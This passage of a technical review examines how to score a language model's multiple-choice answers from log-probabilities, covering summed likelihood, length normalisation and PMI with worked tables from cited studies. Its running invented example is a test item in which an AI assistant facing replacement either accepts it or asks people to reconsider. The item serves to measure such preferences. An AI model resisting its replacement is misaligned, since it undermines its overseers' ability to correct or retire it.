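Other recent work averages log-probabilities from the start. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) scores multiple-choice options this way, and *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) does so to compare a model's current answer with its earlier one. If both answers have valid option letters, *Recompute or Reuse?* scores the letters. Otherwise it scores both answer texts, so it never compares a single letter with a long string.

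### Scoring the whole answer from the first row

An experimenter can look up all the answers' tokens in the row of logits directly after the question, without feeding in the answers. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut systematically, partly for its speed. With the base version of Mistral v0.3 (about 7 billion parameters), an MMLU question took 0.96 seconds when the model wrote its answer and at most 0.10 seconds with the shortcut.

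The four main estimates tried were the logit of the answer's first token, the logit of its last token, the average over all its tokens, and the sum. All the logits come from one row, so adding a constant to every logit in that row doesn't affect the choice under the first three estimates, but it can under the sum when the answers differ in length.

For "Charles Darwin", the average includes the logit of "Darwin" as the first word of the reply, rather than as the word after "Charles". Word order has no effect on the average or the sum, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" always tie if they consist of the same three tokens.

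Ma and colleagues used five models: Llama 3 8B and Mistral v0.3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Flan-T5 XL. The tests included MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the easy part of ARC, a set of school-science questions. They compared the estimates with full decoding, in which the model writes a reply and a program searches it for one of the candidates. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

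| Model and test | Written reply | First token | Last token | Average | Sum | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU | 58.86 | 27.03 | 26.08 | 26.31 | 26.16 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ARC | 91.70 | 37.62 | 34.98 | 38.96 | 38.69 | 25 |
| Mistral v0.3 base, MMLU | 25.51 | 30.17 | 29.53 | 32.55 | 33.13 | 25 |
| Mistral v0.3 base, ARC | 29.27 | 48.68 | 47.52 | 54.44 | 53.32 | 25 |
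| Mistral v0.3 base, CommonsenseQA | 21.63 | 48.42 | 48.88 | 42.52 | 46.79 | 20 |

On MMLU, all four estimates put a capable instruction-tuned model's accuracy close to chance. One reason may be that the first row of logits predicts how the reply opens, while the words of the answer come later. For example, when asked where someone would go to be where the people are, Llama 3 8B Instruct began with "Based on the context of the question" and only then named "populated areas". Instruction tuning raised Llama 3's MMLU accuracy with written replies from 36.53% to 58.86%, while the first-token estimate fell from 29.73% to 27.03%.

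The gains for the base version of Mistral are real but start from a very low baseline. Its written replies did about as well as guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and it answered the question about finding people with unrelated text about a map exercise and a cartoon face. The estimates are useful for recovering some knowledge from a model that can't keep to the question format, but that doesn't make them a good measure of what the model would answer.

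The comparison is also flawed because the methods may have received different prompts. According to the main text and an overview of the prompts, the options were listed in the prompt for decoding but not in the prompt for the estimates. According to the appendix, however, every method received exactly the same input. If the main text is right, some of the gap between decoding and the estimates comes from the prompt rather than the scoring rule.

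Ma and colleagues also did not test teacher-forced likelihood, so their results are not evidence against scoring whole answers that way. This includes their finding that the first row is the most informative, because none of the rows they compared came after the beginning of a candidate answer. On a medical task, they let the model write several tokens of its own reply and then read the estimates from a later row. The number of correct diagnoses recovered fell after the first step and rose again from about the tenth, once the model had finished a stock opening phrase.

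The medical tasks also show how much the choice of token can matter when answers are long. The rule keeps the 20 highest-scoring candidates from a large catalogue, and the researchers count how many of the correct entries are among them. For diagnoses, whose names average almost ten tokens, Llama 3 8B Instruct found 16.60% of the correct entries with the first-token estimate and 52.93% with the last-token estimate. For laboratory tests, the first-token estimate did better, finding 35.49% compared with 20.81% for the last-token estimate. The two estimates barely differ on CommonsenseQA, where answers average only 1.52 tokens and the first token is often also the last.

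### Averaging over questions

The word "mean" may also refer to an average over test questions. If the score for each question is a raw logit, the average includes an arbitrary constant from every question. Averaging log odds or margins avoids this, but the result measures the average size of an answer's lead, not how often the answer wins. For example, if the log odds for answer A on three questions are +6, −1 and −1, the average is +1.33, although A loses two of the three.

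Zhang and colleagues switched off one layer of a network at a time on 300 ConFiQA questions and averaged each layer's effect on the difference in margin between the desired response and its competitor. One layer had a mean effect of only +0.072, but its effect was above +0.5 on 40% of the questions and below −0.5 on 29%, and its mean absolute effect was 1.09. Reports of an average over items should include at least the spread, and preferably the share of items on which each answer wins.

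### When comparing logits is sound

Raw logits can be safely compared when all the candidates are single tokens scored at the same position. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for having a model judge which of two responses is better, takes the logits of "A" and "B" at the first token of the verdict and applies a softmax to those two alone. It also repeats the comparison with the responses swapped.

If a label has several spellings, the experimenter has to add their probabilities, as with bare and spaced letters. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which has a model judge statements about images, does this for "True", "true", "TRUE" and the versions with a leading space. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes summing the logits of equivalent tokens instead. The wording may be loose, since the paper's own example adds probabilities, but the two methods can rank answers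 differently because adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.60 and "a" 0.001, while "B" has 0.20 and "b" 0.01. Adding probabilities gives 0.601 for A and 0.21 for B, so the model is almost three times as likely to answer A. Adding logits ranks B higher, because the product of its two probabilities is 0.002, against 0.0006 for A.

Answers with several tokens qualify if they are identical up to the last token. "Accepts replacement" and "accepts retirement" share their first token, so its log-probability counts equally for both, and the second tokens compete in the same row. If $a$ and $b$ are two such answers of $m$ tokens to a question $q$, then

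$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(b \mid q)} = z_m(a_m) - z_m(b_m).$$

In this case, the difference between the last-token logits is exactly the log odds of the whole answers. An experimenter who writes the candidates can often make them differ in this way. But if both answers continued with "without protest", the log-normalisers would no longer cancel, because "without" would follow "replacement" in one answer and "retirement" in the other. The experimenter would then have to subtract the log-normaliser at every position after the first token where the answers differ.

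## The case for scoring the whole answer by its likelihood

For the invented question about an AI assistant facing replacement, subtracting the log-normalisers gives a sequence log-probability of −4.0 for answer A, "accepts replacement", and −5.0 for answer B, "asks people to reconsider it". Scoring by this sum therefore picks A.

### The probability of an event

The main argument for the sum is that it measures the probability of something that can happen. Exponentiating the two sums gives 0.0183 for A and 0.0067 for B. If an experimenter gave the model the same prompt 10,000 times and drew every token at random from the model's own distribution, about 183 replies would begin with A's tokens and 67 with B's. A's share of those 250 replies is

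$$\frac{\exp(-4)}{\exp(-4) + \exp(-5)} = 0.73.$$

An experimenter could check this prediction by sampling. A mean logit of 13 makes no such prediction.

Reading the probabilities also avoids the randomness of a single sampled reply. If the model had to give one of the two answers, 27% of its replies would be B, even though A is more probable. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that a model may strongly favour a truthful report and still produce a false one when an improbable token is sampled. Shkolnikov therefore infers what the model favours from the ordering of its scores, not from a sampled reply.

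The sum also includes every token of the answer, so it includes the probability of any word that differs between two candidates. Suppose a third candidate were "asks people to forget it", which differs from B only in its fourth word. The first-token score would be the same for both, and the last-token score would compare only how predictable "it" is after "reconsider" and after "forget".

Finally, scoring the whole answer by its likelihood needs no labels, so it works on base models that can't reliably connect a letter with an answer. Qian and colleagues compared test setups on 26 base models of 2 billion parameters, at intervals during training. They looked for scores that rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. For these small models, they prefer the cloze format, scored by the probability of the correct answer. On any one question, accuracy doesn't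 reflect a rise in that probability until the correct answer overtakes the others. In larger models, the lettered format and accuracy became more competitive.

### Knowledge that prompts can miss

A model may assign sensible probabilities to sentences and still do badly when prompted to judge them. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, compared scoring by likelihood with prompting on 4,374 items about basic physical and social facts, using 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters.

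Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The targets place the piano to the right of Ali and to the left of Ali, and each fits only one context. The researchers scored the items in three ways:

- **Likelihood:** they summed the log-probabilities of a target's tokens after each context. The model was correct if the sum was higher after the matching context.
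- **Rating:** the model rated how much sense each combination of context and target made, from 1 to 5.
- **Choice:** the model read both contexts and one target, then answered "1" or "2" to say which context fitted better.

A model earned a full point for matching both targets and half a point for one, so guessing gave 50%. Likelihood did better than either kind of prompt in nearly all cases, although the prompts included two solved examples and the program allowed only valid numbers as replies. Many models gave the same number whatever the item. The main analysis awarded half a point for tied ratings, which kept such models at 50%. When the researchers stopped giving credit for ties, the ratings looked much worse:

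| Model | Likelihood | Rating, no credit for ties |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 73.3% | 2.1% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 80.1% | 35.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.5% | 58.8% |

The table exaggerates the difference somewhat, because ratings on a five-point scale often tie and log-probabilities almost never do. Still, MPT-7B's likelihoods clearly reflected knowledge that its ratings did not. That knowledge was incomplete, since people reached 95% on the same items.

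Ivanova and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Hu and Levy, who found in 2023 that models did worse on a range of linguistic and word-prediction tasks when prompted directly than when judged by their probabilities. This is probably because a prompted model must also understand the instructions. That explanation fits the finding that the gap between likelihood and prompting was larger for smaller models.

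These models all date from 2024 or earlier and received the same prompts, so newer models or better prompts might narrow the gap. EWoK also compares the same target sentence after two different contexts, so the target's length is the same on both sides, whereas a forced-choice test usually compares different answers after the same question. EWoK is therefore good evidence that likelihoods contain knowledge, but it doesn't show that summed likelihoods compare a two-word answer fairly with a five-word one.

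### Where the answer ends

The sum covers only how a reply begins, so a candidate that is also the beginning of another candidate scores too high. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes this problem for a model that gives a total score from 0 to 24. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the probability of "1" includes every reply that goes on to "12". The study's intended rule multiplies each number's probability by the probability that the next token is not a digit.

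Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.30. After "1", it gives "2" a probability of 0.5, the other digits 0.4 together, and everything else 0.1. If the score leaves out the probability that no further digit follows, "1" scores 0.30 and "12" scores 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, so "1" wins. When one candidate begins with another, the longer one can never win under this scoring, because its probability is the shorter one's multiplied by further numbers no greater than 1. If the score includes that probability, "1" scores only 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, while "12" stays close to 0.15 if a third digit is very unlikely.

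Including the probability that the model stops after a candidate can change the winner, even when neither candidate is the beginning of the other. Suppose the model stops after "accepts replacement" with a probability of 0.2, because it often continues with "without protest" or "but objects first", and stops after "asks people to reconsider it" with a probability of 0.8. The logarithms are −1.6 and −0.2. Adding them to the candidates' scores gives −5.6 for A and −5.2 for B, so B now wins. Both results are right, because the model begins its reply with A's text more often than with B's but gives B's text as its whole reply more often than A's.

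Whether the score should include an ending depends on the question. It should if a reply that continues "but objects first" should not count as acceptance. For an instruction-tuned model, the ending can be the special token that closes its turn. A base model is more likely to write a full stop or a new line, and the experimenter can sum the probabilities of several endings. The experimenter has to use the same set of endings for every candidate.

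### Which tokens belong to the answer

The score also depends on where the answer begins. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses average log-probability as a baseline on 1,165 science questions. The average covers the candidate's tokens, including its leading space, but not the question or any special tokens.

This detail matters more for averages than for sums. Suppose both answers to the invented question began with the same introductory phrase, and the experimenter counted it as part of the answer. The phrase would add the same log-probability to both sums, so it would cancel when they were compared. It could still change which answer has the higher average, because it also adds to both lengths. A phrase of 20 tokens with a total log-probability of −1 would give A an average of −5/22 = −0.227 and B an average of −6/25 = −0.240. A would then have the higher average, although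 B has the higher average without the phrase.

Some models produce tokens that are not part of the answer's wording. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate words mixed with tokens marking the sentence's grammatical structure. The study defines a full score, which sums the log-probabilities of both kinds of token, and a terminal score, which sums only those of the words. It uses the terminal score to compare models on the content of their answers. The structural tokens still influence this score, because each word's probability depends on the tokens before it, but the score is not the log-probability of the complete sequence.

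The depression study also adds together the probabilities of each rating's two versions, with and without a leading space, and notes that the highest-scoring rating may then differ from what the model would write. If one rating has two versions with a probability of 0.25 each, its total of 0.50 beats a rating whose only version has 0.40, but a program that always writes the most probable token would produce the second rating.

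### Why longer answers tend to lose

Extra tokens can only lower the sum, so B scores 1 nat below A in the invented item, even though B's average token is much more probable than A's.

Whether the short answer's advantage is a bias depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The sum is correct as a measure of how likely a particular text is, since a specific five-word reply is less likely than many two-word replies. The advantage becomes a bias when the candidates stand for ideas. "Asks people to reconsider it" is one of many ways to express a request for reconsideration, and its probability does not include the others. Ivanova and colleagues list the number of possible paraphrases, along with word frequency, among the surface features that affect raw log-probabilities.

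The usual remedy, dividing by length, has several versions, which Leo Gao sets out in a 2021 post for EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness. For an answer of $m$ tokens, where token $a_t$ stands for $L(a_t)$ bytes of text, the plain sum and its two main corrections are

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \log P(a \mid q), \qquad s_{\text{token}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{m}, \qquad s_{\text{byte}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{m} L(a_t)}.$$

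All three scores use the same runs of the model. A fourth version, which subtracts the log of the answer prior, needs another run. Qian and colleagues divide by characters, which for English text is nearly the same as dividing by bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, an accented letter usually two and a Chinese character usually three, so the two methods can disagree if the candidates are in different scripts.

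Counting the leading space, A has 20 characters and B has 29:

| Score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −5.0 | A |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | B |
| Average per byte or character | −0.20 | −0.17 | B |

Dividing by length changes what the number means as well as which answer wins. Exponentiating the two token averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives B a share of 73%, the same share A had under the sum. Only A's share, which comes from the sum, predicts how often the model would produce one text rather than the other. Qian and colleagues note that such shares are true probabilities of the model only without normalisation. *Recompute or Reuse?* likewise describes a share computed from token averages as a relative preference between two fixed candidates.

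### Why token averages depend on the tokenizer

The number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer, so averaging over tokens can make equivalent models look different. Suppose a second model gives every text the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer splits "accepts replacement" into five pieces: "ac", "cept", "s", "replace" and "ment". A's log-probabilities still sum to −4.0, but their average is now −0.8. If B still has five tokens and an average of −1.0, the second model picks A, while the first picks B.

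According to Gao, the Harness did not report token averages because its designers wanted every test to be independent of tokenization. They instead reported accuracy under the plain sum, called "acc", and under the byte average, called "acc_norm". According to the post, GPT-3's developers had used token averages for most of their tests. Token averages also depend on the tokenizer when only one model is tested, though less obviously, since a rare name may count as five tokens and a common word of the same length as one.

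### When the correction goes too far

An answer's average also rises whenever the experimenter adds a token that is more probable than the current average. Suppose answer A becomes "accepts replacement by the operators". The question has already mentioned the operators, so the three new words are easy to predict. If each has a log-probability of −0.1, the sum falls slightly, from −4.0 to −4.3, but the token average rises from −2.0 to −4.3/5 = −0.86. A then overtakes B's −1.0, even though the added words give no new information and the model is no more likely to accept replacement.

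Dividing by bytes has the same weakness. The extra words lengthen A to 37 characters, which raises its average from −0.20 to −0.12, again above B's −0.17.

The problem also appears in experiments. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, shows that length normalisation frequently over-corrects, replacing a bias towards short answers with one towards long answers. The paper, which ICML accepted in 2026, analyses when each rule is appropriate and finds that their biases depend on how the candidates' lengths are distributed, so neither rule is safe for every test.

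Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes each candidate's posterior probability by combining the model's likelihood with an explicit prior over answer length. This removes effects that grow in proportion to answer length. The method uses log-probabilities the test has already computed, so it needs no additional runs. Across benchmarks and different numbers of solved examples in the prompt, it consistently showed less length bias than either the plain sum or the normalised score.

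A simplified rule, which is not Oostermeijer's formula, illustrates how a prior over length can work. If the prior multiplies an answer's weight by the same factor for each additional token, its effect on the log score is to add a constant $c$ per token:

$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid q) + c\,m.$$

For the invented item, this gives A a score of −4 + 2*c* and B a score of −5 + 5*c*. A wins if *c* is below one third, and B wins if it is above. The experimenter has to state and defend a value for *c*, whereas a similar assumption is left implicit when dividing by length.

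Even this rule doesn't distinguish meaningful words from filler. With *c* = 0.5, A scores −3.0 and B scores −2.5, but the version of A with "by the operators" scores −4.3 + 2.5 = −1.8, which is higher than both. Adding any token with a log-probability above −0.5 would raise the score.

A low length bias doesn't guarantee a valid score, since choosing at random would have no length bias either. On a knowledge test, the experimenter can also check whether accuracy drops. On a preference test, the corrected score may still reflect the style or familiarity of the wording. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho et al. (2026) found that both plain and length-normalised likelihoods were vulnerable to superficial features of the answers, and proposed measuring the effect of the question itself.

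A simpler precaution is to report more than one score. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which introduces a new model design, gives both raw and token-normalised accuracy on the easy part of ARC, so that neither figure looks definitive when answers differ in length. The choice between the two scores matters little for a test unless they disagree, as they do on the invented item, because the result then depends on how length is treated.

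### Making the answers equally long

An experimenter who writes the candidates can avoid most of the problem by giving them all the same number of tokens. The candidate with the highest sum then also has the highest token average, because every sum is divided by the same number.

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained models to judge whether a text came from a model with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights. They scored each candidate answer, such as "16-bit", by its summed log-probability and gave all candidates the same format and token length. They used the sum instead of first-token probabilities because these often differ from what a model goes on to write. Token lengths have to be checked with the tested model's tokenizer, since some tokenizers treat "16" as one token and others as two.

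Scoring rules can disagree even when the answers have equal token counts. In the invented item, the experimenter could replace B with "requests reconsideration", which also has two words. If its sum were −4.5, A would score higher on both the sum and the token average. But the new answer has 25 characters, counting the leading space, so B would still score higher on the byte average, at −0.18 compared with −0.20 for A. The replacement also changes the wording from everyday to formal English, which may affect the probability for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behaviour.

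EWoK's design gives tighter control because it keeps the target sentence the same and changes only the context, so every length correction divides both sums by the same number. A preference test could use this design to show whether a change in the situation makes a particular answer more or less probable, but not which of two answers the model favours in a single situation.

### When models favour long options

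Keeping options the same length also matters in tests that don't add up log-probabilities. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested whether models that read images and text could identify the bird, dog, aircraft, car or food in a picture by choosing among four descriptions. The researchers had GPT-4o write four versions of each question: all options long, all options short, only the correct option short, and only the correct option long.

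These are the accuracies for birds when the options did not name the species:

| Model | All long | All short | Only correct option short | Only correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.17% | 62.83% | 45.17% | 92.83% |
| o4-mini | 71.67% | 66.00% | 44.33% | 91.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.33% | 54.50% | 54.50% | 80.00% |

The models leaned towards *long* options, whereas summed likelihoods favour short ones because of the scoring formula. The models' preference must come from how they process the options they read, since the option identifiers being scored are all short labels. The researchers read the probabilities of these identifiers at successive layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the open models. Over 200 bird questions, the early layers did not favour the long wrong option on average, but layers from 14 onwards did.

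The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The researchers measure it against the version in which all options are long, but shortening the correct answer also gives the model fewer details to match with the picture. When only the correct answer is short, the version with all short options is a better baseline, because the correct answer is about equally long in both. Against that baseline, GPT-4o still loses 17.7 percentage points when the wrong options become long, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses nothing on birds. On dogs, again without names in the options, Claude's accuracy falls from 69.17% to 57.50%.

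Naming the species in the options reduced the bias without removing it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss relative to the version with all long options, on birds with a short correct answer, shrank from 38.3 to 25.4 points. Blurring the pictures made the bias stronger, which suggests that models rely more on length when they have less evidence. If the same holds for text, questions of preference could be especially vulnerable, because they offer no fact to outweigh an option's length.

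Test designers can screen for the problem before they run any model. *EgoTools* (2026), a test about the use of tools in first-person videos, compares the number of characters in each correct answer with the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the seven wrong answers. It also checks the whole test for a systematic difference in length, and sends failing items back for rewriting or to a human reviewer. A preference test has no correct answer, so its designers can instead check whether the options that express one attitude are consistently longer than those that express the other.

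## The case for correcting for how common an answer is

The sum and the length-normalised averages all start from the probability of an answer's text after the question. Critics of these rules argue that this probability depends both on how well the answer fits the question and on how common its wording is in general, and that only the fit should count. In the invented item about an AI assistant facing replacement, answer B, "asks people to reconsider it", scores 1 nat higher than answer A, "accepts replacement", even without the question.

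### Competition between wordings

The argument goes back to Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", which may end up with a lower probability than "puddle".

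Suppose a model assigns "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "puddle" 0.05 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02, but only the last two are options. Whole-answer likelihood favors "puddle", although the idea of a bath has a probability of at least 0.52. The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of every wording of each idea. This works for a number with two spellings, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to express a free-text answer.

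### Subtracting the answer prior

Holtzman and colleagues instead divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. In logarithms, this subtracts the answer prior:

$$\text{PMI}(a, q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a).$$

This score is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much the question raises the answer's log-probability. If the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.0001 to 0.02 and that of "puddle" from 0.001 to 0.05, the first becomes 200 times as probable and the second only 50 times, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score.

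The invented item gives:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Log-probability without the question | −9.0 | −8.0 |
| PMI | +5.0 | +3.0 |

PMI picks A, whereas length normalisation picks B. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalisation may work partly as a crude correction for the prior. If most tokens are about equally common, each extra token makes a text rarer by a similar amount. The invented item doesn't fit this pattern, because its longer answer is the more common one.

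Bayes' rule gives a second way to read the score:

$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}.$$

Since $P(q)$ is the same for every candidate, PMI should rank the answers by how probable each makes the question. All candidates are then scored by the probability of the same text, so their own wordings no longer matter.

Holtzman and colleagues tried this reversal on COPA, a test of causes and effects. Asked why the bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". When the model instead had to predict "the bar closed" after each reason, the probability was higher after "it was 3 AM". Changing the time to 3:30 lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

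On the whole test, the largest GPT-3 scored 85.2% with the sum, 89.2% with PMI and 83.6% on the reversed questions. If competition between wordings had caused most of its errors, reversing the questions should have helped too. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap between PMI and the reversed test to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions. That is plausible, but it leaves the cause of PMI's gain uncertain.

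### What else the subtraction removes

Let $G$ be the group of all wordings that express the same idea as $a$. The answer's probability is the probability of the idea multiplied by this wording's share of it, both with and without the question:

$$P(a \mid q) = P(G \mid q)\,P(a \mid G, q), \qquad P(a) = P(G)\,P(a \mid G).$$

Suppose the question affects how likely the idea is, but not which words the model uses for it. The two shares are then equal and cancel:

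$$\text{PMI}(a, q) = \log P(G \mid q) - \log P(G).$$

The correction removes the effect of the wording, as intended, but it also removes part of the probability of the idea. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer would have ranked the answers by $P(G \mid q)$ alone. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) raises the related objection that an answer suited to many questions gets an artificially low PMI, because its fit with other questions lowers its score on this one.

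Whether this hurts a knowledge test depends on where the wrong answers come from. *PromptNCE* (2026), which estimates PMI by having a model pick the true answer from a list, restates a useful result. If a list contains one true answer and $K-1$ wrong ones drawn at random from the prior, the probability that item $i$ is the true one is

$$P(i \mid q, \text{list}) = \frac{P(a_i \mid q)/P(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(a_j \mid q)/P(a_j)}.$$

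When wrong answers are drawn at random in proportion to how common they are, choosing the answer with the highest PMI is the best possible guess. It makes sense to lower a common answer's score because common answers often turn up as wrong ones. But people who write tests rarely choose wrong answers this way, and if the wrong answers are unusual texts, the correction favors them over the right one.

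An experimenter can estimate how common an answer is by scoring it without the question. These are the accuracies, in percent, that Holtzman and colleagues reported for the largest GPT-3. OpenBookQA is another school-science test.

| Test | Guessing | Question removed | Sum | Token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
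| ARC, hard part | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC, easy part | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the most common answer is right far less often than a random guess would be, and PMI is almost 25 points more accurate than the sum. On HellaSwag, the most common ending is right 43.5% of the time, and PMI lowers accuracy. An older model generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many are odd even without the context, so the prior is evidence of which ending is right. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, so the question-removed score is a useful but unreliable guide to whether PMI will help. PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the 16 test sets, depending on model size.

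### Choosing a neutral prompt

A language model must be given some text to continue, so the probability it assigns to an answer without the question depends on the text used instead. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates with no context "vary wildly", and instead used a short phrase from the task, such as "because" for COPA and "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses "Answer:" for CommonsenseQA, and Wiegreffe and colleagues use only a question mark for their cloze prompts.

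The choice of neutral prompt can decide which answer wins. In the invented item, A leads B by 1 nat after the question, so PMI picks A unless the neutral prompt makes A more than 1 nat likelier than B. Suppose the experimenter changes the neutral prompt to "The assistant", and A then has a log-probability of −7.0 and B has −9.5. The scores become +3.0 for A and +4.5 for B, so B wins, even though the probabilities of both answers after the question are unchanged.

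If the prompt lists the options, the experimenter must also decide whether the neutral prompt should list them. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that its first neutral prompt, which left out the list, was wrong because the model's prior over the options depends on the list and on how many options it has. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried including the list and got lower accuracy than without it. Both can be right, because a list can contain clues to its correct answer. Subtracting a prior that includes the list also removes those clues, which isolates the effect of the question better even if it lowers accuracy.

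### Rare answers and partial corrections

PMI can also give the highest score to an answer that the model would almost never give. Suppose the invented item had a third candidate, "petitions for clemency", with a log-probability of −25 without the question and −19 after it. Its PMI would be +6, higher than A's +5, yet the model would begin its reply with these words only about six times in a billion, compared with 18 times in a thousand for A. Small errors in the prior also matter more here, because models estimate the probabilities of very rare texts poorly.

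Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, subtracts only part of the prior:

$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - g \log P(a), \qquad 0 \le g \le 1.$$

With $g = 0$ this is the plain sum, and with $g = 1$ it is PMI. Kumar sets $g$ for each question by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the question with those after the neutral prompt. One version multiplies each token's two probabilities, takes the square root and sums the results over the vocabulary. If the distributions are identical, the question has added no information and $g$ is 1. The more they differ, the closer $g$ gets to 0.

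With GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, full subtraction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 37.18% to 47.91%, and the partial version reached 49.71%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two answers per question, full subtraction lowered accuracy from 70.67% to 59.96%. The partial version scored 70.78%, which looks like no improvement at all. Splitting the questions by whether the right answer is the likelier one without the question shows what changed:

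| PIQA questions | Number | Sum | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer likelier without the question | 1,195 | 94.31% | 54.23% | 81.00% |
| Right answer less likely without the question | 643 | 26.75% | 70.61% | 51.79% |

Always choosing the more common answer would score 65% on this test, so the sum's 70.67% accuracy depends heavily on the prior. Partial subtraction has the same overall accuracy but correctly answers many more of the questions on which the more common answer is wrong.

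Correcting for how common an answer is does not remove every effect of phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared small models trained only on English or only on Spanish, using ARC-Easy. The English model led by 5.3 points with summed log-probabilities and by 4.4 with PMI, but PMI also lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote their answers, though both got only about a third of the questions right.

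### Does competition explain the errors?

Holtzman and colleagues inferred competition from gains in accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to measure it. The probability that synonyms take from the candidates can't exceed the probability that lies outside the list, which is 1 minus the option mass. Competition therefore cannot have changed the choice if

$$1 - \text{option mass} < P(\text{top answer}) - P(\text{second answer}).$$

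If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would total only 0.45. In the invented item, the option mass is 0.025 and A leads by 0.012, so competition could easily have changed the result. It may not have, because the other 0.975 may lie on texts that express neither answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Listing the options and adding solved examples raised the option mass enormously. With lettered options and two examples, competition could have affected at most about 5% of the choices of the models with instruction tuning. If competition had been the main problem, accuracy should have risen as well. These results are for prompts with one solved example, in percent:

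| Model and test | Format | Option mass | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, CommonsenseQA | Cloze | 1.6 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| | Lettered | 97.3 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci, MMLU | Cloze | 4.4 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| | Lettered | 98.7 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, MMLU | Cloze | 3.4 | 34.2 | 39.9 |
| | Lettered | 99.4 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003, MMLU | Cloze | 4.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
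| | Lettered | 99.9 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

OPT 30B, a base model, put nearly all its probability on the five letters but did no better than guessing. The last two models, which are instruction-tuned, did much better when shown the options. But seeing the list also lets a model compare the answers, so their gains aren't evidence about competition alone.

PMI raised accuracy in nearly all the cloze runs and usually lowered it in the lettered ones. The lettered result is unsurprising because letters have no synonyms to compete with, and the neutral prompt "Answer:" only measures how often a letter follows that word when there is no list to choose from. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend cloze prompts with a correction for base models, and lettered prompts without one for instruction-tuned models. All six models date from 2023 or earlier.

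### How much the question matters

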